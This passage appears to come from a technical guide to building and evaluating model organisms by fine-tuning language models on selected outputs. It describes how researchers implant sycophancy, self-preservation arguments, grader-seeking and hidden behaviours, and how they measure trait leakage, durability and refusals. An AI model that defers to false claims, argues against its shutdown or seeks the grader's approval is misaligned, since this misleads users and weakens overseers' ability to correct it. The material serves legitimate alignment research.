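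Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PRIOR*, did match the number of training tokens. They had 2,000 examples of a model answering questions about images, 1,500 of which involved four or more uses of a tool. They suspected that the useful ones had more reasoning before each use, so they ranked the tool-using examples by the average length of that reasoning. After filtering and adding a proportionate number of direct answers, they had 320 examples containing about a quarter of the tokens. They trained on these for four passes instead of one, so that the student saw about as many tokens as with the full set, and then applied the same reinforcement learning to every model.

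| Training data | Accuracy after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Full set | 66.24% |
| Random quarter, matched in size, tokens and tool type | 66.67% |
| Random quarter, also matched in source, number of tool uses and length | 68.39% |
| Filtered quarter | 69.75% |
| Quarter with the longest total reasoning | 65.15% |

The filtered set beat the simple random set by 3.08 points. The more closely matched random set narrowed that gap by 1.72 points, so more than half of the advantage came from the kinds of example the filter favoured, and the remaining 1.36 points came from the reasoning length itself. With 6,431 test questions, each accuracy has a sampling error of about 0.6 points, so a difference of 1.36 points is suggestive but not conclusive. Ranking by total reasoning length did worse than picking at random, even though it sounds almost the same as the successful rule. Hu and colleagues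 suggest that an example can have a lot of reasoning in total simply because it uses tools many times, with little reasoning before each use.

The random subset should come from the same prompted rollouts as the filtered set, with the elicitation prompt removed in the same way. The instruction to defer has already shifted those rollouts towards sycophancy, so even a random 1,000 may teach a fair amount of it. Comparing the two sets therefore measures the filter's effect beyond that of the prompt. A closer control takes the same number of replies from each user message as the filtered set does. This separates the effect of choosing particular replies from the effect of some user messages contributing more replies than others. It is better to draw several random subsets, since a single one may be unrepresentative.

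The same design could show what each filter contributes by training on sets of equal size that each omit one filter (trait, refusal or coherence). There appears to be no published experiment of this kind, so the usual combination of three filters rests more on reasoning and habit than on measurement. *Fine-Tuning Fine Points*, a summary of a method called active inheritance, describes a comparison of selected and randomly sampled outputs, but the outputs were selected by length, diversity and toxicity.

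The nearest experiment is in *Score Before You Speak* (2025), which trains dialogue models to stay consistent with an assigned persona. The researchers made worse versions of good replies by masking words and having a model fill them in, then scored each version by its similarity to the original. As they added more of these replies to the training set without scores, the model's consistency with its persona fell almost steadily, which supports filtering. But they got the best or second-best results on nearly all measures by keeping every reply and putting its score in the model's input, so that the model could learn to tell good replies from bad ones. A trait dataset could use trait scores in the same way, but the student would then need a score in its input at test time. This would bring back some of the dependence on a prompt that training was meant to remove.

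## Fine-tuning on the selected outputs

Before training, the researcher turns each accepted rollout into a training record, leaving out the elicitation prompt and the judge's scores.

### Making a training record

| Part of the rollout | In the training record? | Counts towards the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation prompt | No | No |
| User's message | Yes | No |
| Reasoning before the reply, if the model writes any | Usually, after editing | Yes |
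| Results returned by tools | Yes | No |
| Reply, including the marker that ends it | Yes | Yes |

Let $z_1, z_2, \ldots$ be the tokens of a record, in order, and let the mask $m_t$ be 1 for tokens the student should learn to write and 0 for the rest. The loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{\sum_t m_t \ln p_\theta(z_t \mid z_1, \ldots, z_{t-1})}{\sum_t m_t}$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights in training. The user's message still matters, because every probability in the reply depends on it. But without the mask, a sycophancy dataset would also train the student to write confident mistakes about Australia. The end marker should count, since a student that never trains on it may not learn where such replies stop.

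When a training program averages the loss over all the counted tokens in a batch, a 400-token reply has ten times the weight of a 40-token one. If the gushing replies are also the longest, the student will learn gushing more strongly than it would if every reply had equal weight.

Tokens also differ in how much they add to the loss. Suppose the student assigns a probability of 0.9 to most words of a sycophantic reply but only 0.01 to "Sydney", because it assigns a higher probability to "Canberra". Each ordinary word adds 0.1 to the loss, and "Sydney" adds 4.6. When the student generated the reply under an elicitation prompt, most of the high-loss tokens are ones that the prompt made likely. When another model generated it, that model's usual phrasing also produces high-loss tokens, so the student learns the phrasing along with the trait.

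The record should otherwise look like the conversations in which the trait should appear. If the model will be used with a standard system prompt, at least some records should include that prompt. Researchers sometimes keep a prompt that names the trait so that the trait won't appear without it.

When a model's optional reasoning mode is off, its chat template (the fixed layout that separates the parts of a conversation) may insert an empty reasoning block. If the same setting is used for examples with and without reasoning, the student can learn to leave its reasoning blank. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) report in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* that this can weaken both the student's general ability and the new behaviour. They chose the setting separately for each example.

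### Reasoning that mentions the removed prompt

Outputs can still refer to the elicitation prompt after it has been deleted. Before its reply about Sydney, a reasoning model might write, "The system prompt tells me to defer, so I'll accept the claim." The reply is a good example of the trait, but training on the reasoning would teach the student to cite an instruction that isn't there.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) faced the same problem in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, where they tested a way to detect whose approval a model seeks. They needed model organisms for which they already knew the answer. They therefore trained one copy of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to serve the user, a second to serve OpenAI's leadership, and a third to serve the grader, the automated process that scores a model's outputs during reinforcement learning.

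The rollouts came from tasks in which the three parties wanted incompatible things. For example, one party might want a program to validate its inputs strictly while another wanted it to skip bad inputs silently. A system prompt specified whom the model should satisfy, and a judge kept only the rollouts whose final action followed that instruction.

The reasoning in these rollouts often quoted the system prompt or appealed to OpenAI's instruction hierarchy, which ranks instructions by their source. The researchers therefore had gpt-oss-120b, the model they were about to train, rewrite the reasoning so that pleasing the chosen party became the model's own goal. Using the same model kept the data on-model. A judge scored each rewrite against a rubric and could send it back for another attempt. The actions, tool calls and all other text stayed the same, so the rollouts still satisfied the filter.

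Højmark and colleagues ran the rewriting several times and kept all the versions, which gave them more training text without changing the actions and let them match the three datasets in size. The user dataset had 6,614 rollouts and 33.74 million tokens. For the other two, they made more rewrites than they needed and sampled down to about the same number of tokens. The grader dataset had 7,006 rollouts and 33.74 million tokens, and the leadership dataset had 6,826 rollouts and 33.86 million tokens. Differences between the model organisms therefore can't come from the amount of training text, although the datasets may still differ in how many distinct situations they contain.

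On held-out tasks of the same kind, with no system prompt naming a party, the organisms served their intended party in 67% to 72% of 54 samples each. The user organism was the weakest on other coding tests. The original model already leaned towards the grader, and earlier versions of the user organism reasoned about satisfying users without violating OpenAI's policies, although their training data did not include that qualification. Rewriting can remove a reference to the prompt, but the student keeps its earlier tendencies. In preliminary runs, more varied rollouts and more passes through the data both helped. The researchers base their case for rewriting on reading the model's reasoning, not on a comparison with organisms trained on the original traces, so the size of its benefit is unknown.

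A simpler option is to leave out the reasoning, as Maiya and colleagues did in Open Character Training. The student then gets no examples of reasoning that leads to the trait, which may matter if it will reason before replying once deployed.

### Adapters, learning rates and epochs

LoRA trains far fewer numbers than full training. A square weight matrix with 4,096 rows has about 16.8 million entries. With adapters of rank 32, meaning the thin matrices $B$ and $A$ each have a shorter side of 32 entries, LoRA trains only 262,144 numbers, or 1.6% as many. Programs usually multiply the correction $BA$ by $\alpha/r$, where $r$ is the rank and $\alpha$ is a constant the researcher chooses. A rank of 32 with $\alpha = 64$ doubles the correction, so two runs with the same learning rate may change the model by different amounts if their values of $\alpha/r$ differ.

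The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights, and an epoch is one pass through the dataset. With $N$ examples, $E$ epochs and $B$ examples per update, training makes about $NE/B$ updates. The table gives the settings for the main runs in the two papers and the number of updates calculated from this formula.

| Trained behaviour | Student | Examples | Epochs | Method | Peak learning rate | Updates |
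|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing answers | Qwen3-4B | 150 | 10 | LoRA, rank 32 | 0.0002 | 47 |
| Animal welfare | Qwen3.5-4B | 2,500 | 20 | LoRA, rank 32 | 0.0001 | 1,560 |
| Self-preservation | Qwen3.5-4B | 1,362 | 3 | LoRA, rank 32 | 0.0001 | 130 |
| Philosophy of impermanence, with replay | Qwen3-32B | 12,919 | 1 | LoRA, rank 64 | 0.0001 | 404 |
| The same, training all weights | Qwen3-32B | 12,919 | 1 | Full | 0.00001 | 404 |
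| Serving one party | gpt-oss-120b | 6,614 to 7,006 | 4 | LoRA, rank 32 | 0.00005 | 3,300 to 3,500 |

These settings worked, but the table doesn't show that others would have done worse. The number of examples in the table is a poor guide to the amount of training. For example, the animal-welfare run had five replies to each of 500 prompts, so over 20 epochs the student trained on each reply 20 times and on each prompt 100 times.

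Too much repetition can visibly damage a model. *AuditBench*, the collection of models with hidden behaviours, includes one trained on synthetic documents about a fictional AI system called PRISM-4. According to *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, that model brought up PRISM-4 when prompted only with "Imagine a world". The same post describes a model that filled its reasoning with junk tokens or left out the tags that should surround it. An auditor could tell that models like these had been altered without detecting the implanted trait.

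Lowering the learning rate is a simple precaution against losing general ability. In *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models for specialised domains and found that smaller learning rates greatly reduced this loss while keeping performance in the target domain comparable. Smaller rates did not prevent it in every case, so they also compared other remedies, including LoRA, averaging model weights, and changing how much each token counts in the training loss. For a trait dataset, it makes sense to try several learning rates, save the student after each epoch, and choose the mildest training that produces the trait on held-out prompts.

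### Training on the reason for a behaviour

The rewritten reasoning in the gpt-oss-120b organisms includes a motive as well as an action. Anthropic researchers reported in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) that training on the reasons for a behaviour can make it generalise better than training on examples alone. De la Fuente and Conmy tested this on three simpler behaviours.

In the simplest test, the student learned to put its final answer in a box, as mathematicians often do. The training data were 150 elementary word problems with worked solutions. One version had only the boxed solutions, and another added a sentence at the start of each solution saying that the assistant always boxes its final answer. The researchers then gave the student non-mathematical prompts, asking for gift advice, recipes, facts and technical help, and counted how often it boxed its answers.

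| Training data | Boxed answers outside mathematics |
|---|---|
| Solutions only | 10.3% |
| Solutions beginning with "I always put my full effort into every question" | 44.5% |
| Solutions beginning with "This is one question from a larger set of problems" | 62.5% |
| Solutions beginning with the reason | 94.5% |
| The same, with the boxed answer left out of the loss | 97.4% |

The last row shows that the student could learn to box its answers without training directly on the boxes. It learned to write the sentence, and a model that has just written that it boxes its answers tends to box them. Supplying the sentence at the start of a reply also made boxing more likely. The sentence didn't have to come first in training, since a related student trained with it in any of the first five positions boxed 95.6% of answers.

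The effect of the unrelated sentences is harder to explain. Adding the reason to the bare solutions produced an 84-point rise, but adding the sentence about a larger set of problems, which doesn't mention boxes, produced a 52-point rise. The researchers suggest that this sentence may lead the student to treat any message as a problem needing a formatted answer, but they don't claim to have explained the effect. Other filler sentences gave 21.5% to 24.7%. The content of the reason clearly matters, but comparing it only with the bare solutions would have greatly overstated its effect.

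Stated rules limited the behaviour less reliably. The researchers started the replies of six other models with instructions such as "box math only". All six boxed more answers in the categories the instruction named, but some still boxed mathematics when the instruction excluded it. This test involved no training, so it doesn't show whether a stated rule would limit a trained trait.

For the animal welfare dataset, GPT-4.1 followed a short constitution to answer 500 everyday questions on topics such as food, pests, pets and clothing. It then rewrote each answer to make the concern for animals more explicit. For a comparison set, it kept the advice in the rewritten answers but replaced the moral reasons with practical ones. On whether there is any good reason to kill a harmless spider, all three versions recommend moving it outside. The original and the rewrite mention that spiders may be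 able to suffer, while the comparison version mentions that moving the spider avoids a mess.

Students trained on the original or rewritten answers showed more concern for animals on 200 held-out prompts than the untrained model or the student trained on practical reasons. They didn't bring up animals when answering coding or factual science questions. Students learned less concern from kind advice alone than from advice with its moral reasons. However, the judge scored the concern expressed in a reply, and the moral versions contained more expressions of concern to imitate.

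The self-preservation data had 454 training prompts with three replies to each. The constitution required the assistant to argue for its continued operation while being honest about its conflict of interest and accepting that humans decide. In 36 test scenarios, another model talked to the student for up to eight turns about matters such as shutdown or replacement, and a judge scored the conversation from 1 to 10. Training on the rewritten replies, which gave the most explicit reasons for continuing, produced the strongest self-preservation behaviour. One student scored 8 in a scenario where it acted as a university help desk during an account migration. The user only wanted a short incident note, but the student kept recommending that it stay available.

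The comparison replies for this trait still argued for keeping the system running, citing lost context and disruption to users. de la Fuente and Conmy acknowledge that the test compares stronger and weaker arguments for continuing, so it can't isolate the effect of giving a reason. Still, if accepted replies show a trait only in their conclusions, rewriting them to include the reasons may make the trait appear more widely. For example, a sycophantic reply could say that the user's years in Australia settle the question. For a model organism with a hidden trait, the explanation may have to go in the model's reasoning, because stating it in the reply would reveal the trait.

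### Replies from the teacher or the student

The researchers took the same first replies from GPT-4.1 and had either GPT-4.1 or the student model, Qwen3.5-4B, rewrite them. Students trained on GPT-4.1's rewrites showed more of both traits than those trained on Qwen3.5-4B's rewrites, but they lost more accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. The same pattern appeared when Qwen3.5-4B wrote the first replies.

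Using a more capable teacher did not prevent the loss of accuracy. With the prompts and first replies unchanged, training on rewrites by GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 5 lowered students' accuracy from 72.7%–74.2% to 57.1%–60.4%, a drop of roughly 12 to 17 points. The student's own rewrites lowered it by roughly 4 to 7 points, to 67.2% after welfare training and 68.9% after self-preservation training. Rewrites by Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model from the student's family, gave similar results, at 67.5% and 69.4%.

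The Qwen teacher produced a weaker animal-welfare trait than GPT-4.1 (1.65 versus 2.03 out of 5). For self-preservation, its rewrites and the student's own gave about the same trait score. The drop in performance also depended on the test. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the animal-welfare students trained on different rewrites showed no clear difference, and on mathematics the two kinds of rewrite lowered scores by similar amounts.

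Prasanna, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities*, trained students on other models' replies to ordinary chat prompts to find out why such training reduces capabilities. Scores on MMLU and an instruction-following test mostly held up, but scores on mathematics problems that need long reasoning often fell. Weak teachers could not fully explain the losses, because replies from stronger models also harmed Qwen students. The training also did not seem to damage the weights in general, because when the researchers tied the other models' replies to a label in the system prompt, Qwen students lost ability under that label but kept it under a different one.

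The researchers think instead that a student picks up the teacher's style of reasoning, which it uses less well than its own style. For instance, after training on replies from a small Llama model, Qwen models stopped laying out their mathematics in their usual way. A small amount of training on their own earlier replies to unrelated chat prompts usually restored most of the lost ability, and so did starting a solution with text from the model before fine-tuning. The researchers describe each piece of evidence as weak alone but find the combination convincing.

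The two papers differ on whether surprising text contributes to the loss of ability. Prasanna and colleagues found only a weak correlation between how surprising a teacher's replies were to the student and how much ability the student lost. De la Fuente and Conmy found that the losses followed surprise closely across different rewriters, although they compared only a few teachers. Both results could hold if surprise matters mainly when it reflects a different way of reasoning. Lists of random-looking numbers, for example, were more surprising than chat replies but did much less damage.

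In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found that how much a model forgets depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the fine-tuned and original models, measured on the new task. SFT does not inherently favour solutions close to the original model, so the choice of data determines how far the model moves. Selecting from the model's own outputs keeps the target among replies it could already write, though a strong elicitation prompt or a strict filter can still make that target far from the original model.

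In the test closest to the trait procedure, Prasanna and colleagues told models to talk like pirates, then removed the instruction and trained each model on its own replies. The models lost little or no ability, except on the instruction-following test, where pirate style directly lowers the score. A researcher whose student can show the trait when prompted should therefore start with on-model data. Off-model data become worth the drawbacks when the student refuses, exaggerates the trait or shows it too weakly.

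### Mixing in replay

Replay can remove much of that harm. De la Fuente and Conmy tested it on Model-Spec Midtraining, a 2026 method from Chloe Li and colleagues for training a model to follow a written specification. The specification in this test was a philosophy of impermanence, meant to make a model less attached to its own survival. De la Fuente and Conmy trained Qwen3-32B on 9,963 Claude Opus replies that included reasoning.

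The researchers tested the trait by measuring how often the model behaved badly in scenarios where self-interest could lead it to murder or exfiltration (moving data out without permission), so a lower rate indicates a stronger trait. For replay, the untrained student answered 2,956 general prompts unrelated to the philosophy. The researchers shuffled these replies into the trait data, where they made up 23% of the examples.

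| Training of Qwen3-32B | GPQA accuracy | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 40% to 46% |
| Trait data by Opus | 48.0% | 1.8% to 2.7% |
| Trait data by Qwen itself | 60.6% | 12.1% |
| Trait data by Opus, then replay by Qwen | 71.2% | 41.0% |
| Trait data by Opus mixed with replay by Qwen | 68.7% | 4.0% |
| Trait data by Opus, all weights trained | 50.5% | 1.3% |
| Mixed data, all weights trained | 65.2% | 4.8% |

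Mixed replay nearly restored the accuracy and weakened the trait only slightly. In all three repetitions, it did better on both measures than trait data that Qwen wrote itself. A student can therefore learn a trait from another model's replies if enough of its training preserves its own way of writing. At the same proportion, a dataset of 1,000 sycophantic replies would need about 300 ordinary ones.

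When the researchers added replay after the trait training, accuracy recovered fully but misbehaviour returned to about its original level. That run came from a separate line of experiments, and the paper gives its murder rate as 35% in one place and 48% in another, so only the direction of the difference is reliable. The table's rows also come from different measurement sessions. In one case, an apparent 8.3-point gap in misbehaviour fell to 0.2 points when the researchers measured both models together.

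The student also has to write the replay data itself. When Sonnet wrote the replies to the same general prompts, the student's accuracy was only 38.9%, compared with 71.7% in a matched single run with replies from Qwen, the student model. Misbehaviour stayed near zero with both. General prompts alone therefore don't protect the student's ability, although replies from a different outside model might.

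Much of the lost accuracy came from questions the student never finished answering. With all weights trained on trait data alone, it gave a recognisable final answer to about 71% of the questions, compared with 98% before training. The student also did worse than the original model on the questions it did finish. Dividing its 50.5% accuracy by 71% suggests that it got about 71% of those questions right, which matches the original model only because the student tended to finish the easier questions. Allowing longer answers did not help.

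Another remedy is to leave the most surprising tokens out of the loss. Masking the 5% of Opus's tokens to which the untrained Qwen assigned the lowest probability raised accuracy from 48.0% to 63.3%, with misbehaviour at 4.3%. Combining this with replay gave 65.7% accuracy but 14.0% misbehaviour, both worse than with replay alone. Some of the most surprising tokens probably express the trait, as "Sydney" does in a sycophantic reply.

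The researchers tested reasoning after replay on GPQA questions, which are unrelated to impermanence, but not on prompts close to the trait data. This gap matters for trait datasets because a sycophantic student, for example, could reason well about chemistry and still reason badly whenever a user makes a confident claim.

### Whether the trait survives later training

Adding replay afterwards erased the trait although none of the replay examples opposed it. Developers often train a model further for other purposes, and someone testing a safety technique on a model organism may do so as part of the test. The trait therefore has to survive training that has nothing to do with it. If the misbehaviour rate is $a_0$ in the original model, $a_1$ after trait training and $a_2$ after later training, the share of the effect lost is

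$$\frac{a_2 - a_1}{a_0 - a_1}$$

A model that goes from 45% to 5%, and then back up to 25%, has lost half of the effect.

de la Fuente and Conmy measured this in two models that Chloe Li and colleagues had released. Both had trained on replies reflecting the philosophy, but one had trained beforehand on synthetic documents about it, the stage called midtraining. The researchers then trained both on general prompts with the student's own answers. At the worst point, the model without midtraining had lost 88% of the effect and the midtrained one 39%. Accuracy on GPQA rose in both as the trait faded. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the researchers treat them as strong evidence about the direction of the difference but not its exact size.

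The midtrained model also had an extra stage of training on the philosophy, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the documents from the effect of more training. In another session that measured both models before the later training, the midtrained model misbehaved less on average (4.3%, compared with 12.3% for the other model) because its exfiltration rate was zero rather than 20.0%, but its murder rate was higher (8.7% compared with 4.7%).

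Further runs suggest that traits trained with LoRA last about as long as those trained with full fine-tuning. The method used for later training mattered more. Continuing to train the same adapter eroded the trait more than merging the adapter into the weights and starting a new one, or training all the weights at a low learning rate. The general prompts mixed into the original training also affected how well the trait survived. Most of these results also come from single runs.

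Højmark and colleagues later trained the gpt-oss-120b organisms on about 20 million tokens of invented documents describing which coding styles each party preferred. The share of actions serving the intended party fell from around 70% to between 37% and 46%, though each organism still chose that party about three times as often as either alternative. The weakened trait was still strong enough for the researchers' measurements. Someone who needs an organism for a longer experiment should measure the trait again after each stage of training.

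Researchers usually train a trait into a model after its ordinary training has finished, and this order may affect research on detection as well as durability. *The Model Organism Lottery* compares that approach with mixing the trait data into the original post-training, the stage that turns a plain language model into an assistant. Traits that were mixed in were fairly often harder for interpretability tools to find. Other training choices also had large and unpredictable effects, even between models that showed the trait equally strongly. A detection tool's success on one model organism may therefore depend on how the researcher trained that organism, so a fair test needs several organisms with the same trait and different training recipes.

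## Testing whether the model acquired the trait

A low training loss shows that the student can reproduce the selected replies, but the student may still answer new messages much as it did before. The researcher therefore tests it on prompts it has not seen and runs the model from before fine-tuning on the same prompts. The researcher also checks whether the trait appears where it shouldn't, and whether training has damaged the student's coherence, its refusals or its work on longer tasks.

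### Expression on held-out prompts

In the main test, the student answers the prompts that the researcher set aside before sampling, with no elicitation prompt, and a judge scores the replies with the trait rubric. A sycophancy test might include the prompt "Mozart's Moonlight Sonata is my favourite piece. Which of his other sonatas should I learn next?" Beethoven wrote that sonata, so a sycophantic student would recommend Mozart sonatas without mentioning the mistake, but so would a student that doesn't know who wrote it. To distinguish these cases, the researcher can ask "Who wrote the Moonlight Sonata?" in a separate conversation, since only a student that answers "Beethoven" there was deferring to the user.

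Test prompts can also measure the wrong tendency. Ye and colleagues found this when testing whether models encourage drink-driving. Their first prompts asked for permission to drive after drinking, so any model that reassures users about everything would score highly. In the final version, 48 of the 80 prompts ask about commutes, road trips, nights out or relaxing after work, and a model shows the behaviour on these only if it brings up drinking and driving itself.

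Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, implanted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including deference to users who are wrong. For the models they trained on conversations, a version of Claude Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote the demonstrations. They used a system prompt to instruct it to act as the fictional PRISM-4 and show the behaviour, and an automated pipeline to elicit clear examples over several turns. They mixed 3,000 of these conversations with 3,000 ordinary ones by the same Claude model, then trained a LoRA adapter for one epoch, computing the loss only on the assistant's messages.

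The test for each behaviour used 50 generated scenarios designed to bring it out. A classifier scored each response from 0 to 10, and a score of at least 5 counted as showing the behaviour. All 56 finished models, including some trained on documents instead of conversations, showed their behaviour more than Llama did before this training.

During these tests, a system prompt identified the models as PRISM-4 but did not name the behaviour. The results therefore show that the models needed no instruction to behave this way, but not that they would do so without the PRISM-4 identity. If a trait is meant to be always present, the researcher should test with and without such a prompt. Fifty scenarios also give only a rough estimate, since a measured rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

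If the student does poorly on held-out prompts, its replies to the training prompts can help show why. If it shows the trait only on the training prompts, it has probably memorised replies, because the data had too few different prompts or training repeated them too often. If it shows the trait on neither set, training was too light or many accepted replies lacked the trait. A person can check the accepted replies by reading a sample. If a student trained to defer to users does so about films but not about medicine, most of the data probably came from easy prompts. If it defers only when the researcher restores the elicitation prompt, some training records may still contain that prompt.

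### The untrained model's base rate

A student that defers on 40% of held-out prompts has learned a lot if the untrained model deferred on 5%, and almost nothing if it deferred on 38%. Ye and colleagues turned this comparison into an acceptance test for datasets. They fine-tuned a model on each dataset and sampled one reply to each of 75 to 96 test prompts. A judge scored each reply as no match with the behaviour (0), a weak or ambiguous match (0.2), a partial match (0.5) or a strong match (1). The dataset's score is the mean over the $n$ prompts:

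$$E = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i, \qquad s_i \in \{0,\ 0.2,\ 0.5,\ 1\}$$

The mean hides some detail. On 80 prompts, a score of 0.05 could come from four strong matches or from twenty weak ones.

To measure the base rate, the researchers sampled four replies per prompt from the untrained model. They estimated the uncertainty with a bootstrap. In each repetition, they drew a new set of prompts at random from the original set, allowing repeats, then drew four of each prompt's replies in the same way and calculated the mean. They did this 2,000 times and took the middle 95% of the means as an interval. A dataset passes only if its score is above the upper end of that interval.

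This rule alone removed 45% of the candidate datasets for encouraging self-harm and 46% for encouraging drink-driving. For the other six behaviours it removed between 2% and 15%.

The rule fails when the untrained model never shows the behaviour. Resampling a set of zeros always gives zero, so a single weak match would be enough to pass. This happened for two behaviours, threatening the user and acting like someone from the nineteenth century. Ye and colleagues therefore also required at least three replies with scores above zero, which removed a further 27% to 28% of the candidates for those two behaviours and at most 1% for the rest.

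A rough calculation shows why three is a sensible minimum. If none of $4n$ untrained replies is positive, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/(4n)$, the usual 95% upper limit. At that rate, $n$ new replies from an unchanged model would contain 0.75 positives on average. If the replies are independent, the chance of at least one positive would be about 53%, but the chance of at least three would be only about 4%.

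### Re-scoring and retraining

The researchers used an inexpensive judge to search for datasets, so the search could have favoured datasets that scored well because of the judge's mistakes. They therefore had Claude Opus 4.8, which had played no part in the search, score the stored replies again. They compared each score only with the base rate from the same judge. Of 9,119 candidates, 72% passed every step. The two judges' scores had a correlation of 0.96 across all the candidates, which suggests that the first judge's mistakes had not distorted the search much.

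Re-scoring corrects for a judge's mistakes, but it can't show whether a new training run would give the same result. Ye and colleagues retrained the model on each of 540 datasets from a later version of their collection, and only 66% of the datasets passed again. The old and new scores still correlated at 0.96, so many of the datasets that failed were probably near the threshold. A researcher with a single trait dataset can easily train two students with different random seeds and require both to pass.

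The later version also has a stricter standard, because the researchers found that fine-tuning on ordinary data could raise some behaviours above the base rate. They trained 40 models on random sets of 150 examples from Tulu 3, a public collection of training data for assistants. A dataset had to score more than three standard deviations above the mean of those 40 models, as well as above the base rate. For example, if the 40 models averaged 0.06 with a standard deviation of 0.02, the dataset would have to score above 0.12. A student that scores above the untrained model but below this threshold may have learned little from the trait examples.

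The acceptance test was built to detect weak effects. One dataset passed with a score of just 0.044, with 5 of 80 replies above zero. Someone who wants a model that reliably defers to users should therefore also set a target, such as deference on 80% of held-out prompts. If the student misses the target and the untrained model already had a high base rate, the student may have had little to learn from the accepted replies.

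### Leakage into other contexts

To measure leakage, the researcher scores the student for the same trait on prompts where it should not appear. *The Model Organism Lottery* reports these measurements for three harmless quirks: stating false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian dishes when discussing food, and mentioning submarines when discussing the military. The researchers trained OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 models with about a billion parameters each. They tested each trained model on 435 prompts about the relevant subject and 1,000 general prompts filtered to exclude that subject.

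To compare seven training methods at equal strength, the researchers adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until the models showed a quirk about equally often on a validation set. They then measured the rates again on separate test prompts. The table gives the test results for the cake quirk in OLMo. In the mixed datasets, half of the examples were ordinary data.

| Training | Examples seen | Quirk on cake prompts | Quirk on general prompts |
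|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.2% | 0.0% |
| DPO within the original post-training | 378,301 | 30.6% | 0.0% |
| Later DPO, mixed | 13,504 | 29.7% | 0.3% |
| Later DPO, quirk data only | 2,688 | 28.5% | 0.1% |
| SFT on chat replies, mixed | 6,720 | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| SFT on chat replies, quirk data only | 3,584 | 30.6% | 0.1% |
| SFT on documents, mixed | 1,440 | 24.4% | 0.1% |
| SFT on documents, quirk data only | 960 | 23.4% | 0.0% |

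All the models in the table except the two trained on documents came within 6 percentage points of the model whose quirk data was included in its original post-training. Strength varied much more between quirks. OLMo models trained to favour Italian food did so in 9.2% to 14.5% of replies about food, compared with 3.0% before training. Excluding the models trained on documents, models trained to mention submarines did so in 74.9% to 80.5% of replies about military subjects, compared with 20.7% before training.

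Trained models showed their quirk on an average of 0.14% of general prompts, compared with 0.02% for untrained models. The highest rate was 2.0%, in the submarine models trained on documents, and no other trained model exceeded 1.0%. Untrained models instructed to show the quirk did so on up to 12.5% of general prompts, even though the researchers had revised the instructions several times.

The researchers also trained models on the replies of an instructed model from the other family, which is close to the procedure for building a trait dataset. These students leaked on at most 3.2% of general prompts, so training can confine a trait better than the instruction that produced the data. However, the researchers only accepted students that leaked on fewer than 1.5% of validation prompts, which partly explains the low leakage. Larger models may also follow a conditional instruction more precisely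 than these small ones did.

General prompts are an easy test of leakage because few of them resemble the trigger. A question about baking bread would be a harder test for the cake models than a request for a poem. For narrow sycophancy, harder tests include prompts in which users make a true claim, express a taste or ask whether they are mistaken. If the student shows the trait on these prompts but not on general ones, the training data needs more ordinary replies to prompts like them. Leakage on general prompts suggests that the data contained too little ordinary conversation of any kind, or that a phrase common in the trait examples now triggers the trait.

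A student can also acquire unintended traits. Ye and colleagues tested their 540 retrained models for 18 behaviours. Among the datasets that again induced their target behaviour, 96% also induced at least one other, and the average was four. It is therefore worth scoring the student with rubrics for several other traits, especially related ones such as flattery or endorsing delusions.

### Coherence and refusals

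The student's replies need the same coherence check as the training data, on both trait prompts and unrelated ones. The study of the three quirks ran an automatic coherence check on all its models and excluded one that failed. If replies are incoherent only on trait prompts, garbled or exaggerated examples probably passed the filter. Incoherence on both kinds of prompt suggests too many epochs or too high a learning rate, which the researcher can check by testing earlier saved versions of the student. Replies that run to the length limit may mean the end marker was missing from the loss.

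To test refusals, the researcher gives the model harmful requests, harmless requests, and harmless requests that sound dangerous, both before and after training. This test needs a large set of prompts. If refusals of harmful requests fall from 96% to 90%, the difference could easily be due to chance with 50 prompts, but with 200 it is fairly clear evidence of a real change.

For a sycophantic student, some of the harmful test requests should include a false claim of permission, such as "You've already confirmed that I'm authorised to do this." If the student refuses plain harmful requests but complies with these, it has learned to defer to claims of permission, and the training data needs examples in which it declines despite the claim. If it also complies with plain harmful requests, a likely cause is that a strict filter removed refusals from the training data, and some ordinary refusals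 of dangerous requests should be added.

A change in refusals can also distort the trait score. Ye and colleagues found that fine-tuning on many unrelated datasets made their model appear to resist being shut down. They believe that the original model often answered questions about shutdown with disclaimers or stock refusals, and that fine-tuning made it more willing to engage. A rise in the trait score may come partly from the fine-tuned model answering more prompts. Comparing scores only on prompts that both models answered would show how much of the rise remains.

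### Longer conversations and tasks with tools

Some traits appear only over several turns. One behaviour that Sheshadri and colleagues implanted was becoming much more peppy as a conversation went on, which a test of first replies would miss. Sycophancy can also appear late, when a student model corrects the user once but gives in when the user repeats the claim. To test for this, another model can play the user for ten turns while the judge scores every reply. If the trait fades after the first turn, the training data probably consisted mostly of single exchanges.

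A student may also behave differently when it works with tools. In an independent replication of Open Character Training, researchers tested ten of the eleven personas in all three original student models. For the chat test, each model replied to 300 ordinary first messages. For the agent test, the same model received a long system prompt with a list of tools and background information, followed by a task. It made tool calls, and the researchers supplied simulated results until it sent an email. A classifier from the original work then predicted which persona wrote each chat reply or email.

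The replication measured accuracy with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each persona. On chat replies, it was 0.94 for Llama, 0.86 for Qwen and 0.91 for Gemma, close to the original results. On emails, it was 0.29 to 0.55. Guessing would score about 0.09, so the emails still showed some of the trained character. Models with only the distillation stage scored 0.18 to 0.26 on emails, which suggests that the introspection stage helped outside chat as well.

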